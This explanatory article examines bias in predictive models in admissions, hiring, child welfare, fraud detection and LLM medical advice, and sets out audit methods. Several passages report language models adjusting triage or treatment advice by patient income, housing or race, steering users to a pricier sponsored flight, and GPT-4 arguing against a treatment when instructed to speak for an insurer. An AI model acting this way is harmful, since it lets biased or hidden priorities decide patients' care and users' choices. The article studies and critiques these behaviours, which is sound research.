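A second model could nevertheless use the embeddings to distinguish men's applications from women's, with an AUC of 99.6%. The scoring model therefore had almost as much information about gender as a gender column would have provided. As *b* rose, the share of women among the top-ranked 20% of applicants fell, reaching practically zero at *b* = 2.5. The average original score of the selected group also fell, because the model was replacing stronger women with weaker men.

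### How the bias gets from the scores to the model

Let π be the probability that an applicant is a man, judged only from the numbers that represent the application. Men's scores went up by an average of *b* and women's went down by the same amount. Among people with the same numbers, the average change was therefore

bπ − b(1 − π) = b(2π − 1)

A model fitted to the altered scores learns this change along with everything else. To measure the result, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each application by swapping names, pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of gender. They define the model's bias as the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions:

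bias = baseline + 2b × average(π for the male version − π for the female version)

The baseline is the difference that would appear without any added bias. The term 2*b* is the gap the researchers put into the labels, and the last term is how much the representation reveals about gender. The model would inherit the whole gap if the representation revealed gender perfectly, and none of it if the representation revealed nothing about gender, because π would then be the same for both versions.

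In this experiment the last term was 0.91. When *b* was 1, the labels favoured men by two points, and the model reproduced about 1.8 of those points, not counting the baseline. A different embedding model revealed less (the term was 0.67) and reproduced less of the bias.

The formula assumes that the bias depends only on gender and that the model fits the labels perfectly. The results followed it closely for the main regression model but less closely for random forests, a more flexible method. Real selectors are unlikely to apply the same average penalty to every woman. They might mark women down more in some subjects, and a model could learn that pattern too.

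### Why deleting gender from the file fails

Removing the gender column had almost no effect, because the documents still contained names and pronouns. Isley and colleagues then replaced these with neutral wording, such as "they" for "she", before making the embeddings. A model could still predict gender from subtler differences in the text, with an AUC of 81.3%.

Suppose that after this editing, π is 70% for a typical man and 30% for a typical woman (invented figures). With *b* at 1, the formula b(2π − 1) gives the man an extra 0.4 points and takes 0.4 points from the woman. The model still inherits 0.8 points of the two-point gap.

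A swapped-identity test would miss this, because once the editing has removed the names and pronouns, the male and female versions of an application are identical and must get the same score. The test can detect a model that reacts to a name, as Collier's did, but passing it doesn't show that the model treats real men and women fairly.

Another possible fix is to score the male and female versions and average the two scores. This also passes the test by design, but in the experiment it selected fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric method described next.

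### The rubric method

Isley and colleagues chose which information to keep instead of trying to remove gender from the text. They worked with admissions staff to list 396 measures that should matter, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of a recommendation. Most came from transcripts. A language model extracted these measures from each application, and the scoring model used them, with some other structured data, in place of the embeddings.

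Gender was much harder to predict from these measures, with an AUC of 61.7%. The model's bias stayed near zero however much the researchers favoured men in the labels. Of the methods they compared, it selected the group with the most even gender balance and the highest original scores.

The embedding model still predicted the altered scores better. The rubric model was more accurate, but this could be seen only by comparing the predictions with the original scores. A real university has only the scores its staff gave, so if those were biased, an ordinary accuracy test would favour the model that copied the bias best.

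The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the rubric came from the admissions officers' own scoring guide and the experiment judged success by those officers' scores. To address this, the researchers repeated the exercise with first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the rubric again selected stronger students than the embeddings did. But it didn't do better on every measure of earlier grades and test scores, and all the evidence comes from one programme.

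A rubric also can't correct a bias toward something it contains. When the researchers rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric model learned to overvalue those degrees. It still passed the swapped-identity test, but as the reward grew, the applicants it selected eventually had lower original scores than those the embedding model selected. The method therefore depends on someone having good reasons for each rubric item and checking its weight.

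### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known hiring case is an internal tool at Amazon that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had scrapped it. The usual explanation is that Amazon had favoured men in the past and the tool learned to do the same.

That is plausible, since employers do discriminate. In an American experiment that Isley and colleagues cite, employers replied more often to applications with names such as Emily and Greg than to otherwise identical ones with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. But Isley and colleagues point out that a tool could learn the same penalty from fair decisions if its inputs left out something relevant to the job and more common among men.

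Suppose an employer hires every applicant who has a certain skill and nobody else. 40% of the men and 20% of the women who apply have the skill, but the model's inputs don't capture it. The best prediction the model can make is that a man has a 40% chance of being hired and a woman 20%, so it gives a negative weight to any word that suggests the applicant is a woman. This is unfair to a woman who has the skill, even though the employer's own decisions were fair. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

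In the admissions experiment, the embedding model also showed bias when none had been added to the labels. It scored male versions about 0.64 points lower than female ones. Yet the officers' scores did not differ significantly between men and women with similar rubric measures. The embeddings had probably missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used gender to stand in for them. With a fuller set of inputs, the bias almost disappeared.

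Isley and colleagues offer this only as an alternative explanation for Amazon, and they had no access to the company's data. Both causes could have contributed. Someone with the hiring records could investigate by adding better measures of skill. If the penalty then disappeared, missing information would be the more likely cause, but the penalty would remain if managers had rejected women who had the skill. The usual account may be right, but the penalty on the word "women's" isn't enough to establish it.

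### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes models that imitate past judgments from those that predict a future event. The St George's program imitated past judgments. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to screen reports about children. The tool predicts a future event, but that event is itself an official decision.

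People call the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, and staff decide whether to investigate the rest. Since August 2016, the tool has scored those other reports from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The developers built the first version of the tool from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014.

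That version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this label because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A removal order is a closer measure of serious harm, but it still requires someone to report the family, an agency to investigate and a judge to agree. If officials investigated some families more readily than others whose children were in equal danger, children from the more readily investigated families would be more likely to have a removal on record.

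The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the ideal target, but the tool's actual target, according to the 2024 paper, is removal. A child can suffer harm without being removed if nobody investigates, and a judge can order a removal that turns out to be unnecessary.

The county has limited one kind of feedback loop. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't directly influence their view of a family. But it does influence which families are investigated. A score of 18 or more usually sets the default to "investigate" if a child under 16 lives in the household, and a score of 12 or less sets it to "don't investigate" if all the children are at least seven. Supervisors can override either default.

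### Audits of the tool and the county's replies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, audited the tool in *The Devil is in the Details*. According to a summary from the ACLU of Florida, the tool could give a household a higher rating because someone in it had a disability. The auditors also found other designs that might discriminate less without meaningful loss of accuracy. They say they asked the county and the developers to comment on the analysis and never got a reply.

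According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced this bias by overriding the tool. In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the data contained errors in the numbers identifying children. The researchers agreed on new processing steps with the county and reran the analysis, according to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

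The county says the tool reduces racial disparities. It relies mainly on three studies: one by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince at Stanford, which the county commissioned; one by Rittenhouse and colleagues; and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. The table shows how much of the original gap between Black and White children disappeared, according to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

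| Study | Investigations | Cases opened | Removals from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (Allegheny) | 32% | 92%* | 100% |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues (Allegheny) | 46%* | 91%* | 73%* |
| Colorado trial | 50%* | not reported | not reported |

The 100% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Rittenhouse and colleagues provide better evidence because they also accounted for other changes over time, using reports that the tool didn't affect. They found that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-scoring reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

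These results are compatible with the Carnegie Mellon finding. The Carnegie Mellon team compared the tool's recommendations with what workers did after seeing them, while the county's studies compare decisions made with and without the tool. If workers and the tool each correct some of the other's mistakes, the gap could be, with invented numbers, ten points with workers alone, eight with the tool alone and three with both.

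More seriously, many of these comparisons treat children with the same score as equally at risk. If past removals made Black families look more dangerous than they were, their scores would be too high, and investigating equal scores at equal rates would still mean investigating too many Black families. An outcome outside the agency's control would be a better check. The Colorado trial measured one, hospital admissions for children's injuries, and the racial gap in these admissions narrowed by 56%. That is encouraging, but it comes from another county. The trial's paper, *Better Together?* (2025), reports that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, but describes its estimates as imprecise.

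How much any tool matters depends on whether staff follow it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When a fault made Allegheny's system show some wrong scores, staff decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Workers evidently had other information about these families, which may be why they could correct some of the tool's errors.

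The county's web page still describes the tool as in use. Families can't find out their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. The county has disputed several points in the AP's reporting in a published response.

### Welfare eligibility and fraud

Software that decides who qualifies for a benefit often applies rules that people wrote, rather than learning from past decisions. Wang and colleagues give the example of Indiana's eligibility system. Such rules can be harsh or wrong, but people can read them, as they can Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses.

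A fraud model trained on past investigations is different, because an agency learns about fraud only when it investigates someone. Rambachan and Roth's theorem predicts that if the developer counts everyone who wasn't investigated as honest, the model will rate a group that officials investigated more often as riskier, even if its members commit fraud no more often than others.

Investigators follow tips and suspicions, so the claimants they pick are not typical of their group. A model trained only on those claimants could overestimate or underestimate fraud in the group. The labels can also be biased if officials record the same mistake on a form as fraud for some claimants and as an honest error for others. Investigating a random sample of all claimants would correct the bias in who is investigated, but not any bias in how officials judge what they find.

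## Do language models carry these priorities into medical advice?

Patients and doctors also get medical advice from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. These general models can also acquire a priority, but from different sources than the spending score did, because they don't predict one hospital's costs or admissions. In some tests, their advice changed with the patient's income or housing.

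### Where a model could get a medical priority

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, so the label is in effect whatever somebody wrote next. Medical text includes treatment guidelines, case reports, doctors' notes and billing rules, and any of these can reflect a limited budget. If a guideline reserves a scan for high-risk patients partly because scans are expensive, a model can learn the rule without the reason for it.

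The text can also give a skewed picture of who gets ill. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports on 1,000 cases of heart failure written by GPT-4. The patient was a man in 90% of them, although men make up only about half of real patients.

Next, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. If the raters prefer cautious answers, the model becomes more cautious. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, thinks this step matters more than biased data. In his view, as reported in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025), human feedback shapes whose perspective a model puts first.

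A hospital can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples such as its own records. This can pass on past decisions, just as training any other model on them can. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency triage, notes that the triage levels in the Boston hospital's public records are nurses' on-the-spot decisions and may include errors.

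Finally, the organisation that deploys the model usually gives it standing instructions, which the user may never see. An insurer could instruct the model to favour denying care, without having to train it.

### Emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds

Omar and colleagues published a large swapped-identity test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models included OpenAI's GPT-4o.

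The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled as low-income. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as for other groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the large number of comparisons.

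The scan results look like an inherited priority. If wealthier people get more scans, text about their care will show it, and a model trained on that text could learn to offer scans to patients who can pay.

The results for Black patients are harder to explain this way. At Kaiser and at the Boston children's hospital, nurses tended to give Black patients less urgent levels than similar White patients. A model that copied those nurses would have sent Black patients to urgent care less often, not more. The models may have learned a stereotype about who is likely to be in crisis, or raters may have rewarded extra caution with patients who seemed vulnerable. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

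It also can't show that the high-income patients got better advice, because some of their extra scans may have been unnecessary. Changing the instructions helped only partly, reducing bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF CODEX.

### Indirect signs of a patient's background

Medical notes seldom call a patient "low-income", but they may mention how the patient arrived or whether they have a regular doctor. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 220 visits from a public sample of the Boston records. For each visit, the model assigned an Emergency Severity Index level without the detail, then with a favourable version of it and then with an unfavourable one.

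For about three-quarters of the details, the average level differed significantly between the two versions. Some details shifted the level in the same direction in both versions, so just mentioning the subject had an effect.

The model tended to assign more urgent levels to patients who arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. The model could therefore rate White patients as more urgent even if race itself didn't affect its ratings. Zhang inferred this from the two findings and didn't measure how large the gap would be.

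Some of these shifts may be medically reasonable. The uninsured patient in the test also "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and someone who has waited longer may be sicker. The ambulance patient had trouble finding transport, which suggests a delay too. A nurse might therefore rate both patients as more urgent, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of insurance or of the ambulance.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models that anyone can download, including versions of Google's MedGemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They took records of 352 visits to a children's emergency department and added one line to them at a time, for example that the patient had no insurance or that the department was overcrowded. They instructed the models to ignore such information.

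Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, changed the triage level it assigned in 16.0% of comparisons. After fine-tuning on about 117,000 cases labelled with nurses' triage levels and 245 handbook-style examples, it did so in only 5.3%. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not always more consistent.

This doesn't show that fine-tuning on nurses' decisions removes the nurses' bias, because a model can pass such a test by giving the same wrong answer to each version of a case. For example, if nurses had often undertriaged children with sickle cell disease, which in the United States mainly affects Black people, a model fine-tuned on their decisions could undertriage them in every version and still pass.

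### Race and sex in later tests

Later tests have found less evidence of differences by race and sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) reported results for 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Young and Matthews chose pain because American doctors have long undertreated it in Black and Hispanic patients. The models rated patients' pain and decided whether to give strong opioids. The patients were of four races and two sexes, which the cases either stated or suggested only through the patient's name.

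None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise. In a smaller first study of four models, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when the case stays the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will differ between the two versions of a case by chance. In earlier research they cite, one medical model changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled drugs. If swapping the patient's race changes 10% of a model's answers and repeating the question changes 9%, race has probably had little effect.

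Random changes are a less convincing explanation for Omar and colleagues' results, because they should favour high-income patients about as often as low-income ones and mostly cancel out over many thousands of answers. The two studies also covered different decisions and used different models. Another audit that Young and Matthews cite may help reconcile their results. It found that emergency triage models made harmful changes in priority when a patient was homeless or had a history of mental illness or drug use, but not because of race, language or insurance. Developers may have worked harder to prevent racial bias than bias against homeless people, though the audit doesn't establish this.

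The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the high opioid dose, depending on the model and setting. A hospital could therefore treat every group equally and still undertreat or overtreat all of them because of the model it bought.

A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, had a similar result. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 scenarios, each presented under 16 conditions that varied race, gender and obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance. According to the abstract in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, none of these factors had a significant effect, although the study was too small to rule out differences that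 would matter to patients. But the service's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Results also vary by country and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Qwen, for instance, suggested less need for pain medication in women and more hospital transfers for uninsured patients. Young and Matthews found no such sex difference in the Qwen versions they tested. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these swapped-identity tests, so these results may not apply to them.

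### The doctor's side and the insurer's side

In a 2025 talk, Kohane described giving GPT-4 the case of a short boy who had low levels of growth hormone with no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended treatment when told to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific-sounding argument for refusing it when told to answer as an insurance representative.

This is one example, and GPT-4 was only following instructions. But the boy's family would see only one of the answers, and might not know whose side the model had been told to take. A fuller experiment would present many cases from the patient's, doctor's and insurer's perspectives, and state the price of treatment in some of them. This would show how much each instruction changes the advice, and whether cost affects it without an instruction to save money.

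Evidence from outside medicine suggests that mentioning a sponsor in a model's instructions can change what it recommends. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots instructions that mentioned a sponsor and asked them to help a user choose a flight. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight, which cost about twice as much, 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. In November 2026, Mount Sinai announced a study that found drug advertisements can influence which treatments AI models recommend.

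### Kohane's Human Values Project

Kohane's Human Values Project tests language models in settings such as rural India and cities in China and the United States. It measures how well the models' decisions match those of local communities, and whether developers can adjust the models to fit local values better.

In an earlier experiment, Kohane decided which patient should come first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude mostly agreed with him on simple cases but agreed much less often on hard ones, especially when both patients urgently needed care. After he showed the models examples of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more often and Claude less often.

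Disagreement with Kohane is not necessarily an error, since he was the only judge. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that triage choices depend on values that vary with the setting, so no single set of answers can be right everywhere. A choice between two patients still reveals something about the decision-maker's values, even if people don't agree on a complete ranking.

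Kohane also co-authored a larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which compares models with a panel of doctors. The team wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient may prevent harm but overrides their wishes.

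The researchers labelled each option by how it affected four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. For each value, Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. If *p* is how often someone picks the first option, the method finds the weights *w* that best fit

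log(p / (1 − p)) = w_AΔ_A + w_BΔ_B + w_NΔ_N + w_JΔ_J

A large weight on autonomy means the person or model tends to follow the patient's wishes even when they conflict with other values. The researchers then convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The comparison covered 12 models and 25 American doctors. The doctors as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Four models, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave it only 6% to 13% and were further from the group than 95% of individual doctors. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were within the doctors' range.

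The models' answers also varied much less than the doctors'. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. A patient who disagrees with one doctor can ask another, but a hospital that uses one model for everyone would give all its patients advice based on the same priorities.

The exact shares are uncertain because only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values when other doctors relabelled the options, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the doctors. The 25 doctors were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals. OpenAI partly funded the work, but its model was among the four outliers. The study also didn't vary the price of care or who was paying, so it can't show whether a model would put an insurer's savings ahead of a patient.

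### A chatbot that changed prescriptions and tests

All of these tests use written cases, but real patients can ask questions, ignore advice or see a doctor who disagrees. Chen and colleagues studied real visits to a public hospital in Sichuan, China, which in June 2025 randomly offered some outpatients a chatbot to use before their appointments. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits.

The chatbot gave very different advice about drugs and tests:

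| Subject of the advice | Included a caution | Recommended without a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% |

Patients' care shifted in the same direction. The offer of a chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only 17% of patients used the chatbot when offered it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the effect on users was

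effect of using it = effect of the offer / share who used it

Prescriptions fell by about 27 points and tests rose by about 16. Total spending didn't change significantly. The researchers found no sign of short-term harm, but they couldn't tell whether patients had avoided unnecessary drugs or missed useful ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of being sued. A developer might be blamed if a recommended drug harms someone, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The researchers also note that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. If their explanation is right, the pattern reflects the developer's priorities rather than past medical decisions.

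The researchers also put patients' first messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models recommended tests without a caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, and drugs in 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that the range for drugs reflects developers' choices, because the medical evidence is the same for everyone.

That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that legal risk was the reason. A chatbot can't examine a patient, so warning about drugs and suggesting a test may be good medical practice. The paper acknowledges that developers may also want to protect patients. Models could also differ because of their training text or their raters' preferences.

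### Tracing a priority to its source

A developer could find where a priority came from by testing the same model at each stage: after training on text, after training on ratings, after fine-tuning, and after adding the deployer's instructions. Aljohani and colleagues did this for fine-tuning, and Kohane did it on a small scale for instructions in the growth hormone case.

The evidence on the effect of ratings is only indirect. An earlier pain study found treatment differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews point out that these models came before developers trained chatbots to follow instructions and behave acceptably, so the bias must have been learnable from text alone. Later training may have removed much of it, which would explain why newer models show so little. But the newer models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the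 effect of ratings.

Outsiders can make a better comparison when a developer releases versions of a model from before and after this later training, as Google did with a small version of MedGemma. They can test most commercial models only as finished products. A hospital that buys one can still run the same cases with and without its own instructions, repeating each several times to allow for chance. If the advice changes consistently, the instructions are responsible. If an unwanted priority remains without the instructions, it came with the model, but the hospital can't tell whether the training text or the ratings caused it.

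## How can a model be tested against what patients needed?

A model can pass a swapped-identity test and still underestimate how ill people in one group are. To find that fault, an auditor has to compare the model's scores with a separate measure of what patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues explain how to do this in their 2021 playbook, which draws on their work with hospitals, insurers and regulators.

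### The playbook's audit

The playbook treats a model as biased if two people with the same score have different needs depending on their group. The steps of the audit lead to a graph that can show whether this happens.

1. List every algorithm in use or in development. The playbook counts any number that staff see when making a decision, so a simple points score belongs on the list too. Staff may not think of such a score as an algorithm, so it helps to search the medical records for column names containing words such as "risk", "index" or "predict".
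2. Find out which decision each algorithm serves, by asking the people who use it.
3. Write down the ideal target and the actual target next to each other, and judge whether the difference could hurt some group.
4. Choose the groups to compare, such as racial groups, rural and urban patients, or speakers of different languages.
5. Rank patients by score and divide them into bands, such as tenths.
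6. Plot the average need in each band, with a separate line for each group and error bars to show the uncertainty.

If the lines overlap, patients with the same score are about equally sick across groups. If one group's line is higher, its members have to be sicker to get the same score. The gap matters most around the cut-off, where the score determines who gets help.

The third step can reveal a problem before anyone analyses data. For example, a hospital may want to know who will develop heart failure, but its model may predict whether a code for heart failure will appear on an insurance bill. Whether the code appears also depends on the patient's doctor and the hospital's billing habits.

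Many organisations don't record race. The playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses, which works well enough for comparing groups but is less reliable for individuals.

### A perfect model that fails the audit

In an invented example, a hospital has two groups of 100 patients, A and B, and one nurse who can give extra help to 20 of them. The hospital chooses the 20 with a model that predicts how many specialist appointments each patient will have next year, and the predictions turn out to be exactly right. A thorough health check then shows how many long-term illnesses each patient has.

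| Predicted appointments | Actual appointments | Patients in each group | Average illnesses, group A | Average illnesses, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 20 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The hospital selects everyone with a score of 8, ten patients from each group. But the group B patients it turns away with a score of 6 have 4.5 illnesses on average, while the group A patients it accepts have 4. The model correctly predicts that group B patients will get fewer appointments for the same illness.

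An accuracy check compares the second column with the first and shows no errors. To find the problem, the auditor has to look at the last two columns, which contain data the model's developer may never have collected.

### What fairness metrics compare

Developers often check a model with a fairness metric, a number that summarises how differently the model treats two groups. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 of these metrics in 42 papers. Of these, 48 compare how well a model predicts the recorded label in each group, for example by its AUC, its calibration or how often it misses a case. Matos and colleagues point out that using such metrics means accepting the existing pattern of care as the standard. The appointments model would score perfectly on all of these comparisons.

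The other 15 metrics don't use the label. Most of them compare groups' average scores or the share of each group that the model selects. These can reveal differences that don't appear in the label, but they can't show who needs help. The appointments model selects 10% of each group, so it passes this kind of check as well, although group B is sicker. An accurate model can also fail the check, because if a disease is twice as common in one group, the model should select more people from that group.

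Only one of the 63 metrics measures whether using the model would do patients more good than harm. It calculates the net benefit in each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and prevalence is how common the condition is in the group. The weight *w* sets how much a false alarm counts against a found case. At a cut-off of 20%, *w* is 0.2 / 0.8, so four false alarms cancel out one found case. Net benefit is closer to what a hospital cares about, but the label still defines what counts as a case. If a case means having eight appointments, the net benefit of the invented model is 0.10 in both groups.

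Fairness metrics are still useful when the label is sound. They can detect a model that predicts worse for one group, as with the fingertip oxygen devices. Matos and colleagues advise plotting calibration separately for each group and reporting the uncertainty, because some groups are small. The playbook's graph is nearly the same, but it shows need instead of the label on the vertical axis.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that improving a model's calibration on a biased label, for instance by fitting a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness relative to patients' true needs.

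In the example, a patient with three illnesses has six appointments in group A and four in group B. A model given only the number of illnesses, and trained on equal numbers of such patients from each group, predicts five for both. This treats equally sick people equally, but a calibration check shows that the prediction is too low for group A and too high for group B. If the developer corrects this by adding the group as an input, the group B patient's score falls from five to four.

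### Why one measure of need is not enough

The hospital in the example had the results of a thorough health check. Real auditors usually have to work with diagnoses, and doctors don't diagnose every illness. Suppose doctors have diagnosed all of group A's illnesses but only two-thirds of group B's. At a score of 8, only four of group B's six illnesses have been diagnosed, which matches the number of diagnoses in group A. The same happens at every other score, so the two lines on the graph coincide and the biased model passes the audit.

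Mhasawade and colleagues work out what an auditor can conclude from an imperfect measure. Let *N* be the true need, which nobody recorded, and *s* the score. The audit is meant to test whether

E[N | s, group A] = E[N | s, group B]

or, in words, whether average need is the same in both groups at each score. The auditor can check this only for some recorded measure *M*, such as a blood test. If *M* is a consequence of need and people with the same need have the same pattern of results in both groups, a gap in *M* at equal scores means there is also a gap in need. But if *M* shows no gap, there could still be one in *N*, because *M* may be too crude to pick it up. If *M* is itself biased, neither result settles the matter without further assumptions.

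Obermeyer and colleagues recommend using several measures, such as the laboratory results and blood pressure they used in the care-management study. A blood pressure reading doesn't depend on a doctor having recognised a disease, but the patient has to turn up for it. If all the measures come from people who see a doctor, agreement between the measures is weak evidence about people who don't.

If a group has less access to doctors but still has more diagnoses than another group at the same score, undiagnosed illness probably makes the true gap larger than the measured one. If the graph shows no gap, undiagnosed illness could be hiding one.

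The auditor should also measure need before the programme starts, or while the model runs without anyone acting on its scores. Otherwise, if the extra help works, high-scoring patients will look less needy than they were.

### AEquity

Drawing the playbook's graph for a new label requires a trained model and enough patients at each score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a way to compare candidate labels earlier, using a small sample.

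The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Its reconstructions improve as it trains on more records, until extra records hardly help. AEquity uses the shape of this learning curve to estimate how many examples of a group the network needs. If a label marks similar kinds of Black and White patients as high-risk, the estimates for the two groups should be about the same. If they differ, the label probably means something different in each group.

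Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the three labels from the care-management study, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. AEquity reports its estimates as powers of two, so a difference of 1 between groups means one needs twice as many examples. Among high-risk patients, the difference was 0.47 when the label was total cost, or about 1.4 times as many examples. The difference was also significant for avoidable cost, but for active chronic conditions it was not distinguishable from zero. The results therefore supported using active chronic conditions, the label that had selected the most Black patients in the original study, and AEquity needed only a small part of the data to produce them.

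The researchers already knew which label to expect, so this is more a demonstration than an independent test. In another data set, a national health survey, AEquity measured a smaller difference between Black and White participants when the label was death within five years than when it was death within one year. That smaller difference alone doesn't justify using the five-year label in a hospital that needs to know who is in danger now.

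Developers can also use AEquity to decide whether to collect more data from one group or from both. Gulamali and colleagues used it this way for chest X-rays, and the difference in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The 29% reduction was for consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material. For that diagnosis, the model got worse for both groups, with AUC falling from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

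A label can also mark similar patients in both groups without marking the sickest ones. AEquity is best used to find suspicious labels quickly. People still have to propose candidate labels and decide which comes closest to the ideal target. Gulamali and colleagues say that if all the labels are distorted, new ones are needed, which can be slow and expensive to obtain.

### Finding out about untested patients

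An auditor can't graph the need of a patient nobody tested, but sometimes it isn't too late to test them. One of the playbook's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. It trained a model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, used it to score everyone, and planned to post home testing kits to the highest-risk people who had never been tested. In early results, the model disproportionately picked out patients of colour and residents of poorer areas.

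The kits would show whether the model was right about the people it rated as high-risk. To learn how many cases it missed, the partner would also have to send kits to some people with low scores, preferably chosen at random.

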